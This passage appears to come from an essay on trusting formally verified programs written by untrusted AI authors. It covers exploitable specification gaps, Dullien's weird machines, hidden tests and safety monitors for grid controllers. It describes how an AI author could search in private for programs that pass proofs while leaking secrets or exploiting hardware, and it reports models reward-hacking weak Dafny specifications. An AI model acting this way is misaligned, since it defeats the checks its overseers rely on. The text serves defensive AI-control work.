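| 1 in a million (the gaps are independent) | 1 in a million million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

A second check hardly slows down a patient author if it shares half of the first check's gaps. Two reviews by the same AI model, or two specifications by people who misread the same sentence in a standard, may well share that many gaps.

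These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured g for a real system. The formula may underestimate the risk, since a capable author would read the specification, find a gap and write a program that exploits it, which takes far fewer than a million attempts. It may also overestimate the risk, because most wrong programs would be no use to the author, so g should include only those that both pass and do what the author wants. If there are none, g is zero and more searching won't help. Closing a gap completely is therefore more useful than adding another test that catches most of the programs that exploit it.

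If the author has the specification and a copy of the checker, it can do all this searching in private and show the company only one program with a valid proof. A hidden check helps because the author can't search against it. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one in a million of the bad programs that pass everything else. However long the author searches in private, one submission then has a one in a million chance of succeeding, and a hundred submissions have a chance of about one in 10,000. The company should therefore investigate when a program fails a hidden test, rather than return the error message and wait for the next version. Hidden tests also have to be hard to predict, so they can't be taken from published test vectors.

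Researchers have already observed parts of this threat. During training, models learned to write programs that exploited weak Dafny specifications, which doesn't require any intent to deceive. AI models asked to look for faults in proof kernels found some. In the hax study, a person deliberately got an incorrect Ed25519 program through full verification. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI system combining these steps to get harmful code past a proof checker.

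### Programming the states that the model omits

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) explains why a gap in the machine model can give an attacker much more than a small, random effect, such as a crash.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each paired with a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server then deletes both. A password is a 32-bit number, so each guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching the password for any given secret.

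The programmer has an *intended machine* in mind, with a set of states and a rule for what each input does. The program imitates this machine on a real computer, which has many more states. Some of these represent states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls all the rest *weird states*. A programming error, a hardware fault or a damaged copy of the program can put the computer into a weird state.

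A program that enters an unintended state normally keeps running, and it applies rules that make sense only in intended states. Each new input changes the state again, so an attacker can use inputs as instructions. The result is a *weird machine*, a computer that nobody designed and whose instructions the attacker has to discover. An *exploit* is a program for this machine that violates a security property.

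Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the passwords and secrets in a plain array and searches it from the beginning. The other is more efficient and uses *linked lists*, in which each entry contains a pointer to the next. Dullien then imagined an attacker who can stop the server once, flip any single bit of memory outside the processor's registers, and let the server continue.

In the linked version, the attacker flips a bit so that one pointer is off by one cell. The server then misreads an entry and treats one of the attacker's stored secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret as the password, the server deletes the misread entry, which overwrites another user's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the other user's secret.

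The array version resists the same attacker. Dullien proves that anyone could obtain the same output without flipping a bit by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. The bit flip therefore gives the attacker almost no advantage, since there are 4.3 billion possible passwords.

Dullien's attacker only sends inputs to a program somebody else wrote, but an untrusted author also chooses the program. Both versions of Dullien's program implement the same intended machine, so both could have a valid functional-correctness proof in a model where memory never changes by itself. The author could submit the linked version and truthfully say that it is faster. On hardware vulnerable to row-hammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, that choice could make the program exploitable. This is an inference from Dullien's result, and nobody has observed it.

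In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) argues that many programs can satisfy the same proof conditions, and that some may do extra work that the proof neither describes nor forbids. Vanegue looks for opportunities for such extra work in the safety policy, the memory model, the machine description and the logic itself. An ideal system would allow only one program for each proof, but it would also reject harmless optimizations. A more practical system might count how often a program uses each register or piece of memory, though nobody had built a complete one when Vanegue wrote.

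Vanegue also recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures. A signature shows that nobody has changed the program since its author signed it, which doesn't help if the author is the threat.

Complexity generally favours the attacker, according to Dullien, and experts have repeatedly declared a fault harmless before somebody exploited it. Dullien prefers defences that detect a large class of weird states and stop the program quickly, whatever the attacker planned. Such a defence also helps against a dishonest author, provided somebody else writes it.

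### What limits an untrusted author

A company can make the gaps harder for such an author to exploit by keeping the specification small and fixed, allowing only one output for each input, using simple hardware and few interfaces, and not revealing where the program will run. How far it can do this depends on the program.

| | Sorting routine | Cryptographic library | Power-grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
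| Specification | Two clauses | Published standards | Safety rules and a model of the grid |
| Choice of output | None, for whole numbers | None, if the caller supplies the random values | Often several acceptable actions |
| Hardware | Can be very simple | Often a fast processor that strangers share | Computers, sensors and switches |
| Interfaces | One function call | Up to thousands of functions | Sensors, operators and other controllers |
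| What the author has to know about its use | Nothing | Little, but the purpose is obvious | The grid in detail |

The sorting routine gives the author very little room to exploit gaps. The company can test both clauses by hand and check the proof with several kernels, though it still has to limit the running time and clear the memory afterwards. The author would also have trouble targeting a particular victim, because the company doesn't have to reveal whether the list contains salaries or football scores.

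Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a stronger form of this restriction, in which a system is trained only on mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover, so that it knows little about the outside world. Most agents that write verified programs today are general-purpose models that know a great deal about the world, so withholding a program's purpose from them helps only if they can't guess it from the specification.

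For a cryptographic library, the company can ask for only the calculations, as functions that have exactly one correct result. It can write the random-number code itself and check the compiled program for timing leaks. The library's size is harder to deal with, so the company should order only the few functions it needs.

The author of a cryptographic library has its best remaining opportunity in the hardware. Many sequences of instructions compute the same function, and an author who understands the processor better than the reviewers could choose one that leaks secrets through an effect missing from their leakage model. GoFetch showed that such effects exist in ordinary processors, although the code it attacked was not deliberately written to leak. Running the library on a simple processor would remove many of these effects, but the library would be slower.

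The power-grid controller is different because the author has to know the grid to do the job. The controller also chooses among acceptable actions all day. Each action could satisfy the specification while the whole series moves the grid into a state that the model of the grid describes wrongly. A checker that tests the program against the same model would not detect this.

The grid controller at least has a safety property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues call safety specifications routine in controller design, where engineers often require a system to stay within a safe region. Dodds's objection therefore applies less to a grid controller than to a web browser, while Dickson's applies more because weather, equipment and people all affect the grid. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile in power plants and water treatment as protection against internal faults, but he does not expect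 a guarantee about the physical result.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving a self-driving car a main system with an ambitious specification and a backup system with a smaller one that covers only core safety. While the car is moving, monitors check the world model's assumptions and switch to the backup if any fail. On a power grid, an untrusted program could propose actions while a small monitor blocks any that would exceed fixed limits. The monitor that kept DARPA's test helicopter inside its zone worked on the same principle.

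This limits the harm to what the monitor permits, so the monitor's rules become the specification that matters most. People who don't depend on the untrusted author should write and test those rules. The monitor also needs accurate sensor readings, so the untrusted program should have no way to change them.
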